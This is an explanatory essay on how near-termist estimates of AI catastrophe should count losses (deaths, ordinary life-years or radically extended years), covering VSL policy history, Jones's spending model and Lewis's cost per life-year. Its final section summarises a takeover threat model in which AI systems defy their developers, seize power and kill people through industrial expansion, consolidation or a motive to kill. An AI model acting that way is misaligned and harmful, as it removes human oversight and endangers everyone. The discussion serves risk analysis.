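# Deaths or life-years: how AI risk estimates limited to people alive today should count what is lost

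## What an estimate limited to people alive today has to count

A near-termist estimate is a calculation of how much reducing a risk is worth, giving no weight to people who do not yet exist. Here the risk is an AI catastrophe, in which AI kills all or most of the people then alive. Economists and philosophers use such estimates to work out how much governments or donors should spend to make a catastrophe less likely, and sometimes how fast anyone should build the most capable AI systems. The answers depend heavily on what the estimate counts as lost: the people killed, the years they would ordinarily have had left, or also the years that AI-driven medicine might have added to their lives.

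Two papers conclude that the benefits to people alive today can justify large spending on reducing catastrophic risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of national output every year on reducing that risk makes sense in most of the scenarios he models, even when he sets the value of future generations at zero. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing up to $400 billion. They conclude that the benefits to Americans now living justify the cost.

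### Why leave out people who do not yet exist

Much of the case for preventing human extinction rests on longtermism, the view that the value of our acts depends mainly on their effects in the far future. The best-known argument starts from the enormous number of people who could live after us. If their lives would be good, and if a future with more good lives is better, then extinction would be an overwhelming loss, and the deaths of the people alive at the time would be a small part of it.

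Shulman and Thornley see two problems with using this argument to guide democratic governments. Many people reject the premise that the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Accepting the argument also gives reason to impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction, which most people who use the argument don't want and voters would not tolerate. An estimate limited to people alive today avoids both problems.

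*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site where people compare ways of doing good by their results), points out that longtermists, despite their name, often work on events only ten or twenty years away. They are concerned with the long-run consequences of those events. A longtermist and a person who cares only about people alive today may therefore have the same catastrophe in mind, in the same year, and differ only in which losses they count.

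The main philosophical reason for leaving future people out is the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome matters through its effects on particular people, so creating new happy people adds little or nothing. SoGive, a charity-research group that commissioned a survey on the subject, contrasts it with a total utilitarian view, which may give a future human the same weight as one living today. On the person-affecting view, the people a catastrophe kills lose something, but those who are never born as a result do not, because they never exist to suffer a loss.

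Strictly, the view covers future people as well as people alive today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* states the intuition behind it as the idea that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person, and a child born next year can certainly be harmed. But large policies affect which people come to exist, which creates the problem the entry is named for. In the entry's environmental example, the responsible choice very probably makes no particular future person better off, because it brings different people into existence. People alive today are the same people whichever policy we choose, so "better off" and "worse off" have a plain meaning for them. Limiting the count to them is partly a moral position and partly a way to avoid this problem.

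It is hard to say how many people give little weight to the unborn. Good Good Good's *New study* describes two online surveys of US adults, with 1,000 respondents in total, in which Americans appeared to care substantially about future generations and to underestimate how much other Americans care. But a speaker in Cold Takes' dialogue *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* remarks that most people today act as though they ignore the future. Both may be true, and neither settles whether people accept the longtermist premise, since someone can want a stable climate for whoever is alive in 2150 and still think that nobody would be wronged if no one were alive then.

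Nor does a person have to hold the person-affecting view to make a near-termist estimate. Jones has a term for future generations in his model and notes that any positive value for it would raise the justified spending, so his baseline works as a floor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts a person-affecting perspective for one paper and leaves the impersonal perspective, which takes in all possible future generations, for later work. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* uses the restriction as a stress test: does reducing the risk of extinction still come out ahead of other causes when future people count for nothing? (Its answer is a doubtful one, that the costs per life come out roughly level.)

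### The terms of the calculation

An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. To think about small probabilities, Shulman and Thornley suggest imagining an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ in the ways we are uncertain about. If a measure would prevent a catastrophe in 1 of every 1,000 of those worlds, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point. An "expected death averted" is therefore an average over possibilities and does not correspond to any identifiable person.

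A life-year is one year of life for one person. Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) also weight each year by how good it is. On the usual scale, a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in a state half as good counts as 0.5. Bostrom departs from this scale in one of his cases, where a year of life after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is worth two years of life now. The sums below use plain life-years to keep the length of life separate from its quality.

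The mortality hazard is the chance of dying in a given year. If it stayed at a constant value *h* throughout a person's life, the chance of surviving *n* years would be (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and adding up those chances for every *n* from zero onwards gives a life expectancy of 1/*h*. A constant hazard of 1% a year means 100 more years on average, and one of 0.1% means 1,000. Real hazards climb with age, so actuaries work out the average years left at each age from a life table, which lists death rates by age. A constant hazard is the simplest way to model a cure for ageing, because the hazard then stays where it was in youth. Small changes in a hazard that is already low make a very large difference to life expectancy. Raising it from 0.05% to 0.08%, for instance, cuts life expectancy from 2,000 years to 1,250.

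### The formula

With these terms in place, the value of an action that makes a catastrophe less likely is

**expected loss averted = cut in the chance of catastrophe × people killed × loss per person**

The reduction in risk has to be measured in percentage points, which is easy to get wrong. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* uses an estimate by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. The post assumes 30 years of spending, or $3 billion. The 1% could mean a full percentage point or a hundredth of the existing risk, and the post assumes the latter. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk, it gets a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Among 8 billion people, that saves an expected 8 million lives, at $375 each. If the 1% meant a full percentage point, each life would cost $37.50.

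A global catastrophe need not kill everyone. Shulman and Thornley define one as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population that stays below 9 billion over the decade they consider. Cutting the chance of such an event by 0.1 percentage point therefore lowers each person's risk of death by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 percentage point. This saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation among 330 million Americans.

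A near-termist estimate must also count only victims who are alive today, and the later the catastrophe comes, the fewer of them there will be. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans already alive in 2025. The correction is much larger over a century. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* objects that it multiplies a century's risk by today's population, even though future people gradually replace present ones over that time and those who remain grow older. The objection is right, and it applies to any estimate that spreads the risk over many decades.

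The loss per person is the factor that near-termist estimates measure in different units. It can be one death, a number of years, or a sum of money. The sum is usually based on the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death averted. Jones uses $10 million. The multiplication works equally well with any of these units, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Better forecasts of AI risk would not settle the choice either, because two people who agree on the chance of a catastrophe can still disagree about what each victim loses.

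### One action, three totals

Suppose an action cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, and the danger is close enough that the victims would be the people alive now. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024, and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives the same figure for July 2026. *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), from the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS, gives 8.3 billion for that month. We can use 8.2 billion, since the difference of about 1% doesn't affect anything that follows.

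To count the years lost, Bostrom estimates that people alive today have an average of roughly 40 years left without superintelligence. He puts their life expectancy at roughly 1,400 years if medicine could keep everyone's mortality rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

| What counts as lost | Loss per person | Expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|
| The death itself | 1 death | 8.2 million deaths |
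| Ordinary remaining years | 40 years | 328 million life-years |
| Ordinary remaining years and extended years | 1,400 years | about 11.5 billion life-years |

Ordinary remaining years are those a person alive today would have left without a catastrophe or major life extension. Extended years are those that would be added by radical life extension, meaning medical control of ageing that lets people live far beyond today's maximum lifespan. Of the 1,400 years in the last row, 40 are ordinary and 1,360, or about 97%, are extended. The total also depends on everyone now alive getting the treatment if the catastrophe did not happen. Anyone who thinks that is less than certain would have to scale the extended years down.

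In every row, the action prevents the same catastrophe with the same probability for the same 8.2 billion people, yet the last total is 35 times the one above it. To get the same increase from the first factor of the formula, the action would have to cut the risk by 3.5 percentage points instead of 0.1. If the action cost $3 billion, the sum in the Effective Altruism Forum post, it would cost about $366 per expected death averted. The cost per life-year would be about $9 counting only ordinary remaining years and 26 cents with extended years included. A donor who compares AI safety with malaria nets by cost per life-year would therefore judge the same grant very differently depending on which years are counted.

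All of this happens without a single future person in the sum. There are four main positions on which total to use:

- Each person killed counts as one death, and every death counts the same.
- The loss is the number of years that the people killed would ordinarily have had left.
- The loss also includes the extended years, since these would have gone to people who are alive today.
- Extended years should stay out of a near-termist estimate, because they bring back the speculative future value that such an estimate sets out to avoid.

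## Counting deaths: every life the same

An estimate that counts deaths needs only a population and a probability. Nobody has to forecast how long the victims would have lived, so the estimate is the same whether medicine would have added nothing to their lives or a thousand years.

The moral case for counting deaths is that people have equal worth, so each death should count as one. A person of 80 has the same claim to protection as a person of 20, and a government that valued her life less would be treating her as a lesser citizen. Similarly, if longer lives counted for more, people who could expect life-extending treatment would get more weight than people who could not, and they would probably be younger and richer.

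Public policy also mostly counts every life the same. According to the Cato Institute's *What Are 750,000 Senior COVID Deaths Worth?*, US agencies, with rare exceptions, use one value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone, regardless of age, gender, income or type of death. An estimate that counts deaths can therefore use a figure that governments already use, and its conclusions can persuade officials who have no interest in philosophical questions about future people.

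### How economists put a price on a death

Economists estimate how much money people give up to avoid a small risk of death, either by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs or by surveying people. They divide that sum by the change in risk to get the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose each of 100,000 people will pay $110 for a safety measure that cuts their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $11 million, and the measure prevents one death among them on average. The VSL is then $11 million, the Cato Institute's figure and close to what several federal agencies use.

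The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small risks of death, so nobody in this example has agreed to die for $11 million. The rate becomes less reliable as the risks grow.

Agencies don't estimate a new value of a statistical life (VSL) for each rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps a default figure and updates it. EPA (2016) started from $4.8 million in 1990 dollars and adjusted it for inflation and rising incomes, assuming that a 10% rise in income raises the VSL by about 4%. The result was $9.7 million in 2013 dollars. In its later guidelines, EPA (2024) accepts that an ideal value would come from the people a policy affects and would reflect the change in their life expectancy. It uses the default because it lacks the time and money to find that value for every policy, so valuing every life the same is partly a practical choice as well as a principle.

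This equal treatment also applies only within a country. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* puts the average VSL at $107,000 in the poorest group of countries and $6.4 million in the richest. A worldwide total built from national VSLs would therefore give a death in the richest group, on average, about 60 times the weight of a death in the poorest. To count every life the same, an estimate has to count deaths directly or apply one dollar figure to everyone.

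### What Jones's model recommends

Jones applies a value of a statistical life of $10 million to AI risk in the United States, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American. That is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). The payment protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more, so it can be spread over time. If the risk arises only once, in the next 10 to 20 years, 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, provided the spending is effective.

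Jones takes Covid-19 as a rough benchmark. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones grants that the analogy is limited and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. But many experts put the risk from AI at 0.3% or higher. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

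The model then asks how much the money would achieve. A representative person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, and at the end of that period the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. More spending on safety makes it less likely. The best level of spending is the one at which another dollar would do equal good in either use. Jones's baseline assumptions are:

- With no spending on safety, the chance of extinction is 1%.
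- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

A simplified version of his solution shows how these combine:

**share of GDP to spend each year ≈ (removable share × risk × value of life) − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × number of years)**

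The formula uses the value of life at the time the danger arrives. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left in ten years, so Jones lowers the $10 million to $7.5 million. Discounted at 1% a year, that is worth roughly 120 years of consumption. The first term is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6, and the second is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 0.2. The difference is 0.4, which would mean spending 40% of GDP.

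The approximation fails at such a high level, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and people miss consumption more as they give up more of it. Solved exactly, the model recommends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
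|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, equal in size to the present one | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random from ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in about a third of the runs, where the risk was low or the money did little to reduce it. For example, the best amount is zero when the risk is 0.1% and everything else is at the baseline.

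The weakest inputs concern effectiveness. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely, and no experiment supports that range. The simulations therefore show how well the conclusion holds up given his own uncertainty, but they don't measure how likely safety spending is to work. The 1% risk is also a thousand times larger than the 1-in-100,000 risk in the wage example. Jones's model allows for some of this, since giving up consumption hurts more as spending rises, but the $10 million figure still comes from people's choices about much smaller risks.

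Halving the value of a life still leaves Jones's recommended spending at 8.3% of GDP. A person who accepts Jones's figures for risk and effectiveness can therefore justify a very large safety budget by counting deaths alone, without including any years gained from longer lifespans. This may also hold outside the United States. Jones's recommendation is a share of income, and *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* finds that in other countries the VSL rises slightly more than in proportion to income, so a life is worth a broadly similar multiple of income in poorer places.

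### The "senior death discount"

US agencies have tried to vary the value they assign to a life by age, and the best-known attempt failed within months. In 2003 the EPA analysed Clear Skies, a plan to reduce air pollution, under new guidelines from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) reported that the analysis valued the lives of people over 70 at $2.3 million and those of younger Americans at $3.7 million. The lower value made pollution controls look less worthwhile because older people were among the main beneficiaries.

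Environmentalists called the EPA's practice of placing a lower value on older people's lives the "senior death discount". *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*, in the Los Angeles Times, described a small protest in Los Angeles where demonstrators wore stickers offering 37% off. The discount also came up often when the EPA's administrator, Christie Whitman, toured the country to hear older people's environmental concerns. At the last stop, in Baltimore on 7 May 2003, she announced that the agency would drop the practice, which she maintained had never shaped policy. The EPA's chief economist, Al McGartland, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the discount was "objectionable at some fundamental level".

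OMB's reason, given in a report to Congress that EPA's *Public Listening Sessions* quotes, was that the evidence on how the VSL changes with age was mixed. Better data would remove this objection to an age adjustment, but not McGartland's.

In *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay* (2004), by contrast, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein urged the government to focus on life-years instead of lives. This change would probably reduce the calculated benefits of protecting elderly people significantly and increase those of protecting children.

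Everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that gives more weight to the young gives each person more weight when they have the most years to lose. This is a good answer to the charge that such a rule discriminates against the old. A single VSL is also unequal, because it puts a higher value on each remaining year for people who have fewer years left. Suppose a 5-year-old has about 75 years left and an 85-year-old has about 6. Valuing both lives at $10 million puts about $133,000 on each of the child's years and about $1.7 million on each of the older person's.

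OMB's Circular A-4 of September 2003 tells agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the circular rules out varying the VSL by age but recommends that agencies consider reporting life-year values as well. It also says they should use a larger value per life-year for senior citizens, but doesn't specify how much larger. The larger value partly offsets the fewer years older people have left, so the two methods give closer results.

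The Biden administration replaced the circular in 2023. In the new version, OMB still told agencies that longevity "may be only one of a number of relevant considerations" (quoted in Kniesner and Viscusi 2024, *A Tale of the Tails*). President Trump rescinded the new version in January 2025, which restored the 2003 text. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi had wanted OMB to update its procedures for estimating the VSL, and he now also offers advice to whichever administration next revises the circular.

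The next dispute was about children. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, decided that its sensitivity analyses would use a value of about $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult one. Richard Trumka, one of its commissioners, welcomed the change in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives*, predicting that it would save "countless kids from horrible deaths". In February 2026 the commission returned to one VSL for all ages. In its *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026), it objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that none dealt with product safety. It also saw no logic in halving the value on a person's 18th birthday.

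All this gives some support to counting deaths, though less than the uniform practice suggests. The agencies kept a single figure partly because they lacked good evidence for any other, and partly because older voters objected. OMB still recommends considering life-years as well. The practice has also narrowed. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the agency will still quantify the cuts in emissions, and that the Clean Air Act never required it to weigh industry's costs against monetised health benefits.

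### Two events with the same death toll

Suppose two accidents each kill 1,000 people. The victims are all 5 years old in the first and all 85 in the second. A count of deaths makes the accidents equally bad, but with the same round numbers as before, the first destroys 75,000 life-years and the second 6,000.

Many people who firmly believe in equal worth would still call the first accident worse. This is consistent, because two people can have the same moral standing and lose different amounts. The 85-year-old has as strong a claim to police protection or a fair trial as someone with longer to live. But a near-termist estimate measures how much a catastrophe takes from its victims, and their equal standing doesn't determine how much each of them loses.

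A defender of counting deaths could reply that governments should ignore the difference even if it is real, because officials who start ranking citizens by what they have left to lose are unlikely to stop at age. This is a reasonable rule for officials, but a defender who argues this way concedes that the official count is an incomplete measure of the loss.

The idea of averting a death is also problematic because, without radical life extension, everyone now alive will die within about a century whether or not AI kills them. If we counted deaths regardless of when they happen, preventing the catastrophe would count as achieving nothing for people alive today, since all 8.2 billion would die either way. The count therefore has to cover only early deaths. But if the date of a death matters that much, it is hard to explain why bringing it forward by 75 years should count the same as bringing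 it forward by 6.

An AI catastrophe that kills everyone affects each age group in proportion to its share of the population. Two projects that reduce that risk at the same date therefore rank the same whether we count deaths or ordinary remaining years, because switching units multiplies both totals by the same average number of remaining years per person. The choice of unit starts to affect decisions when the alternative saves people of a particular age, as malaria prevention does.

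### Whether a VSL already includes a lifespan

Jones's estimate doesn't treat a death as a fixed unit. He cut the value by a quarter, from $10 million to $7.5 million, because the ten years lost were a quarter of the person's remaining years. By the same reasoning, extra centuries of life should raise the value.

The economist Kip Viscusi makes the connection explicit. Solum (2026), in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Viscusi describes the VSL as containing a stream of values, one for each expected year of life. The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is the amount for a single year. If a person has *n* years left and discounts later years at a rate *r*, the two are related by

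**VSL = VSLY × [1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + … + 1/(1 + r)ⁿ]**

Viscusi's estimates from fatality rates by industry and occupation put the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) between $600,000 and $800,000 at a discount rate of 3%. He finds that the VSLY is substantially lower with no discounting and more than doubles at a discount rate of 10%.

The same formula roughly shows how longer lives would change a VSL. The table below shows the value of one year for a person with 40 years left and a VSL of $10 million, then applies that yearly value to Bostrom's 1,400 years. For simplicity, the calculation assumes both lifespans are certain.

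| Discount rate | Value of one year | VSL with 1,400 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $250,000 | $350 million |
| 3% | about $433,000 | about $14.4 million |
| 10% | about $1.02 million | about $10.2 million |

With no discounting the VSL rises 35 times, exactly as the count of life-years does. At 3% it rises by less than half. Jones's own upper value happens to be close to that. He lets the value of a life go as high as $15 million to reflect some of the benefits of AI, "such as longer lives", and the recommended spending rises from 15.8% to 20.2% of GDP. (Longer lives do more work in his 2024 model of growth against risk, where they can justify accepting a fairly large chance of catastrophe.)

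Existing evidence doesn't show that people's willingness to pay would follow this formula. If it did, children and young adults should have the highest VSLs. *A Tale of the Tails* argues that adding a premium for children's longer life expectancy would conflict with how the VSL changes with age in people's observed choices. The paper recommends life-year values for the narrower purpose of pricing small changes in life expectancy. Willingness to pay also depends on income, and a 25-year-old with sixty years ahead of her may have very little money to spend on safety. We also can't infer from today's wages what an extra thousand years would be worth, because hardly any of the workers whose wages were used in the estimates expected to get those years.

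The VSL could rise if a treatment for ageing started to work. People who planned for much longer lives might demand more money to take a dangerous job. An agency that re-estimated its VSL would then be counting some of the extended years, even if it still reported deaths averted and gave every citizen the same value.

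## Counting the years people would ordinarily have left

The case for counting life-years is that death is bad because of what it takes from the person who dies. This is why the accident that killed 1,000 five-year-olds seemed worse than the one that killed 1,000 85-year-olds. Philosophers disagree, though, about how to measure the loss.

Health economists have used this idea for decades. Most treatments lengthen or improve a life without rescuing anyone from certain death, so a health service choosing between a cancer drug and a hip replacement needs a unit that covers both, usually the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY). Epidemiologists who compare diseases also calculate "years of life lost" by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by the years that people of that age could have expected to live. The World Health Organization builds life tables for its member states, using the United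 Nations' population estimates for almost all of them.

Researchers estimating AI risk can use this method with the same data, entering the whole population where an epidemiologist would enter the deaths from one disease.

### From people to years

The calculation is

**life-years lost = the sum, over every age, of (people of that age × average years they have left)**

The count requires the number of people at each age and a life table. The United Nations still lists the 2024 edition of its *World Population Prospects* as the current one, and the next is due in July 2027. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives the UN's projection for July 2026 in five-year age groups, which add up to 8.30 billion people. GeoRank, a statistics site, publishes the UN's world life table for 2026. The table lists the average age at which people who have reached a given age will die,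 so the years they have left are that figure minus their current age.

Take the 595.5 million people aged 30 to 34. Their average age is about 32.5, and people of that age die on average at about 78.25. They therefore have 45.75 years left each, or 27.2 billion years between them. Doing the same for all 21 age groups and combining the results into six bands gives:

| Age | People (billions) | Average years left | Life-years (billions) |
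|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 2.00 | 68.9 | 137.8 |
| 15–29 | 1.90 | 55.1 | 104.8 |
| 30–44 | 1.75 | 41.3 | 72.4 |
| 45–59 | 1.39 | 28.1 | 38.9 |
| 60–74 | 0.92 | 16.8 | 15.4 |
| 75 and over | 0.34 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| **World** | **8.30** | **44.8** | **372.0** |

(Because of rounding, some rows don't multiply out exactly.)

If everyone died tomorrow, people alive today would lose about 372 billion years they would ordinarily have had left, an average of 44.8 years each. People under 30 make up 47% of the population but would lose 65% of those years, while people aged 60 and over make up 15% and would lose 5%. Counting deaths instead of years would triple the older group's share of the loss.

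The accuracy of the total depends on the life table. GeoRank describes life expectancy as a snapshot, because it applies one year's death rates to the rest of people's lives and doesn't allow for medical progress. GeoRank's figures agree with other presentations of UN data. INED's *All countries*, from the French institute for demographic studies, gives the same life expectancy at birth, 73.8 years. Inter Press Service reports that in 2025 men of 65 had about 16 years left and women about 19, which GeoRank's table also implies.

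A single world table gives today's children slightly too many years at current death rates, because they are disproportionately African and life expectancy in Africa is only 64.4 years. Africa has 19% of the world's people but, on INED's figures, more than a third of all births. Medical progress would counteract this error by lengthening children's lives.

A separate table for each country would fix the error but create a moral problem. According to GeoRank, a 30-year-old can expect to reach 87 in the longest-lived country and only 65 in the shortest-lived. With national tables, a 30-year-old's death in the first country would count for about 1.6 times as much as one in the second, largely because of where each person was born. A world table gives people of the same age the same weight.

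Not all of these years would be healthy. GeoRank cites WHO estimates that a newborn can expect about 62 years in full health, and a 60-year-old about 14 of the nearly 22 years they have left. Counting only healthy years would lower the average by roughly ten, to about 35 per person, and bring the world total to about 290 billion. This correction is noticeable but small compared with the disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is.

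### Why life expectancy minus age gives too low a figure

A quicker method estimates the years left by subtracting the population's average age from life expectancy at birth. With the 2026 figures, the mean age is 34.3 and life expectancy at birth is 73.8, which leaves 39.5 years. The full calculation gives 44.8 years, so the quicker method undercounts by about 44 billion life-years over the whole population.

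The reason is that life expectancy at birth includes people who die young. On GeoRank's table, 83.1% of newborns will reach 60, and those who do will die at 81.7 on average. For the overall average to be 73.8, the other 16.9% must die at about 35:

**73.8 ≈ (83.1% × 81.7) + (16.9% × 35)**

A 60-year-old cannot belong to the second group. The early deaths lower the average at birth, but they don't affect how long she has left. The correct figure for her is 81.7 − 60, or 21.7 years, whereas the shortcut gives 13.8.

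The error grows with age. At 80, subtracting age from life expectancy at birth gives minus six years, although people of that age have about eight and a half years left. The error also occurs where life expectancy is higher. The United Nations' *Life expectancy at specified ages for each sex* lists life expectancy for Algerian men as 78.2 years at birth and 23.8 more years at age 60, while subtraction would give 18.2.

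Bostrom used a version of this shortcut to reach his figure of 40 years. He subtracted a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 and rounded the difference. The median age is 31.1, about three years below the mean, because there is a long tail of older people. Using the median therefore raises the estimate by about three years, while using life expectancy at birth lowers it by about five. Rounding lowers it a little more, and the result is about 11% too low.

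The correction matters little for Bostrom's own argument, which compares 40 years with 1,400. Using 44.8 years makes the longer life 31 times the ordinary one instead of 35 times. But the correction directly changes an estimate that counts only ordinary years. An action that cuts the chance of universal death by 0.1 percentage points saves 372 million life-years in expectation, up from the 328 million calculated using 40 years each for 8.2 billion people. If the action costs $3 billion, the higher figure gives about $8 per life-year.

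### Lewis's estimate

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis made one of the first estimates of this kind, covering extinction from any cause. He wanted to test the common assumption that reducing extinction risk matters only to people who think it good to bring more happy people into existence. He started with 7.6 billion people and subtracted their mean age, 38, from a life expectancy of 70.5, a step he called very naive. That left 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in all.

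Both of Lewis's inputs make his estimate too low. His mean age of 38 is too high even for 2026, when the mean is 34.3, and the world was younger in 2018. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* gives UN counts for 2015 and 2020 which imply that about 43% of his 7.6 billion people were under 25, compared with just under 40% of people now. His life expectancy is slightly low, since GeoRank gives 72.4 for 2018. Correcting the two inputs raises the difference to at least 38 years, and replacing the subtraction with a life table adds several more. At today's average of 44.8 remaining years per person, his 7.6 billion people had about 340 billion years left, 38% more than he counted.

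To turn the years into a price, Lewis made two further assumptions:

- The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, so that it is 1 in 10,000 in any one year.
- Spending $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of that risk. The chance of extinction in a given year would fall from 0.0001 to 0.000099, which is a cut of one in a million.

Cutting the risk by one in a million would save 247,000 of the 247 billion life-years, at about $4,000 each. Lewis treated several inputs as uncertain, and the average cut in risk in his model was a little larger, about 1.3 in a million. At that average, the $1 billion would save about 330,000 life-years, at about $3,000 each. Yet his headline cost is $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

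The gap probably comes from averaging the cost per life-year. Suppose a $1 billion project is equally likely to save 100,000 life-years or 560,000. Each life-year costs $10,000 in the first case and about $1,800 in the second, which averages to about $5,900. But the project saves 330,000 life-years on average, so a donor who funded many such projects would pay about $3,000 per life-year. Averaging the costs gives most weight to the cases where the money achieves least. The lower figure is the right one for an expected-value estimate, so Lewis's $9,200 probably makes reducing the risk look about three times as expensive as his own assumptions imply.

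Correcting the years left lowers both costs by the same proportion, from $9,200 to about $6,700 and from $3,000 to about $2,200. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty about what the money achieves. Lewis says that someone who thinks the risk is ten times smaller, or ten times harder to reduce, should expect a cost ten times higher. By comparison, demographers know very well how many years people have left.

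Lewis concluded that the price compared badly with the best global health programmes but well with additional healthcare spending in rich countries. He added that anyone should be suspicious if reducing the risk of extinction had turned out to be the most cost-effective option on a view it was never designed to suit.

### When the catastrophe comes later

The figure of 372 billion life-years is the loss if everyone dies now. People alive today live about 8 billion of those life-years each calendar year. After a decade, they will have lived about 80 billion, and something like 650 to 700 million of these people will have died of other causes. A catastrophe in 2036 would therefore take about 290 billion life-years from the survivors, around a fifth less than one today.

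For Lewis, this means that $1 billion spent ten years from now would buy less than the same sum spent today, even if it reduced the risk by just as much. He suspects that the risk of extinction is lower now than it will be later in the century, which would make his even spread of 1% too generous to near-term spending. If the danger from AI is concentrated in the next ten years, most of the 372 billion life-years are still at stake, but a near-termist estimate would count far fewer if the danger came in the 2060s.

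Some people with a person-affecting view would reject this decline. Lewis gives the example of a bomb set to go off in 1,000 years. Its victims do not exist yet, but planting it still seems to harm them. A view that counts everyone alive when the bomb goes off would keep the total roughly level, with a small reduction as populations age. But it would no longer be limited to people alive today, and it would run into the nonidentity problem.

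### If a takeover kills only some people

All these totals assume that everyone dies. Many forecasts of AI risk concern something broader, a takeover in which AI systems that defy their developers seize effectively all power, and some people might survive that. The calculation then needs one more factor:

**expected life-years saved = cut in the chance of a takeover × share of people killed × 372 billion**

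Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate that share in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood is an AI safety research group). His guess is that a takeover would kill about 50% of people then living in expectation, and that there is about a 25% chance it would kill everyone. He describes three ways in which people could die:

- **Industrial expansion.** AI systems with full power might build on such a scale that they boiled the oceans or broke up the Earth for materials. Greenblatt puts the chance that this kills a large share of people at about 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%.
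- **The takeover itself.** Killing large numbers of people might make it easier to seize or keep power. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, he expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
- **A motive to kill.** AI systems might have goals that involve killing people or altering them beyond recognition. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

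Together these come to roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The overall expected share of people who die is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about 51%.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AI systems would have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive, and this number lowers his estimate of deaths more than any other. Keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and he estimates that it would reduce the resources the AI systems eventually control by well under a billionth. A very weak preference could therefore be enough, though he sees a 20% chance that it would not be, for instance because several AI systems were racing each other.

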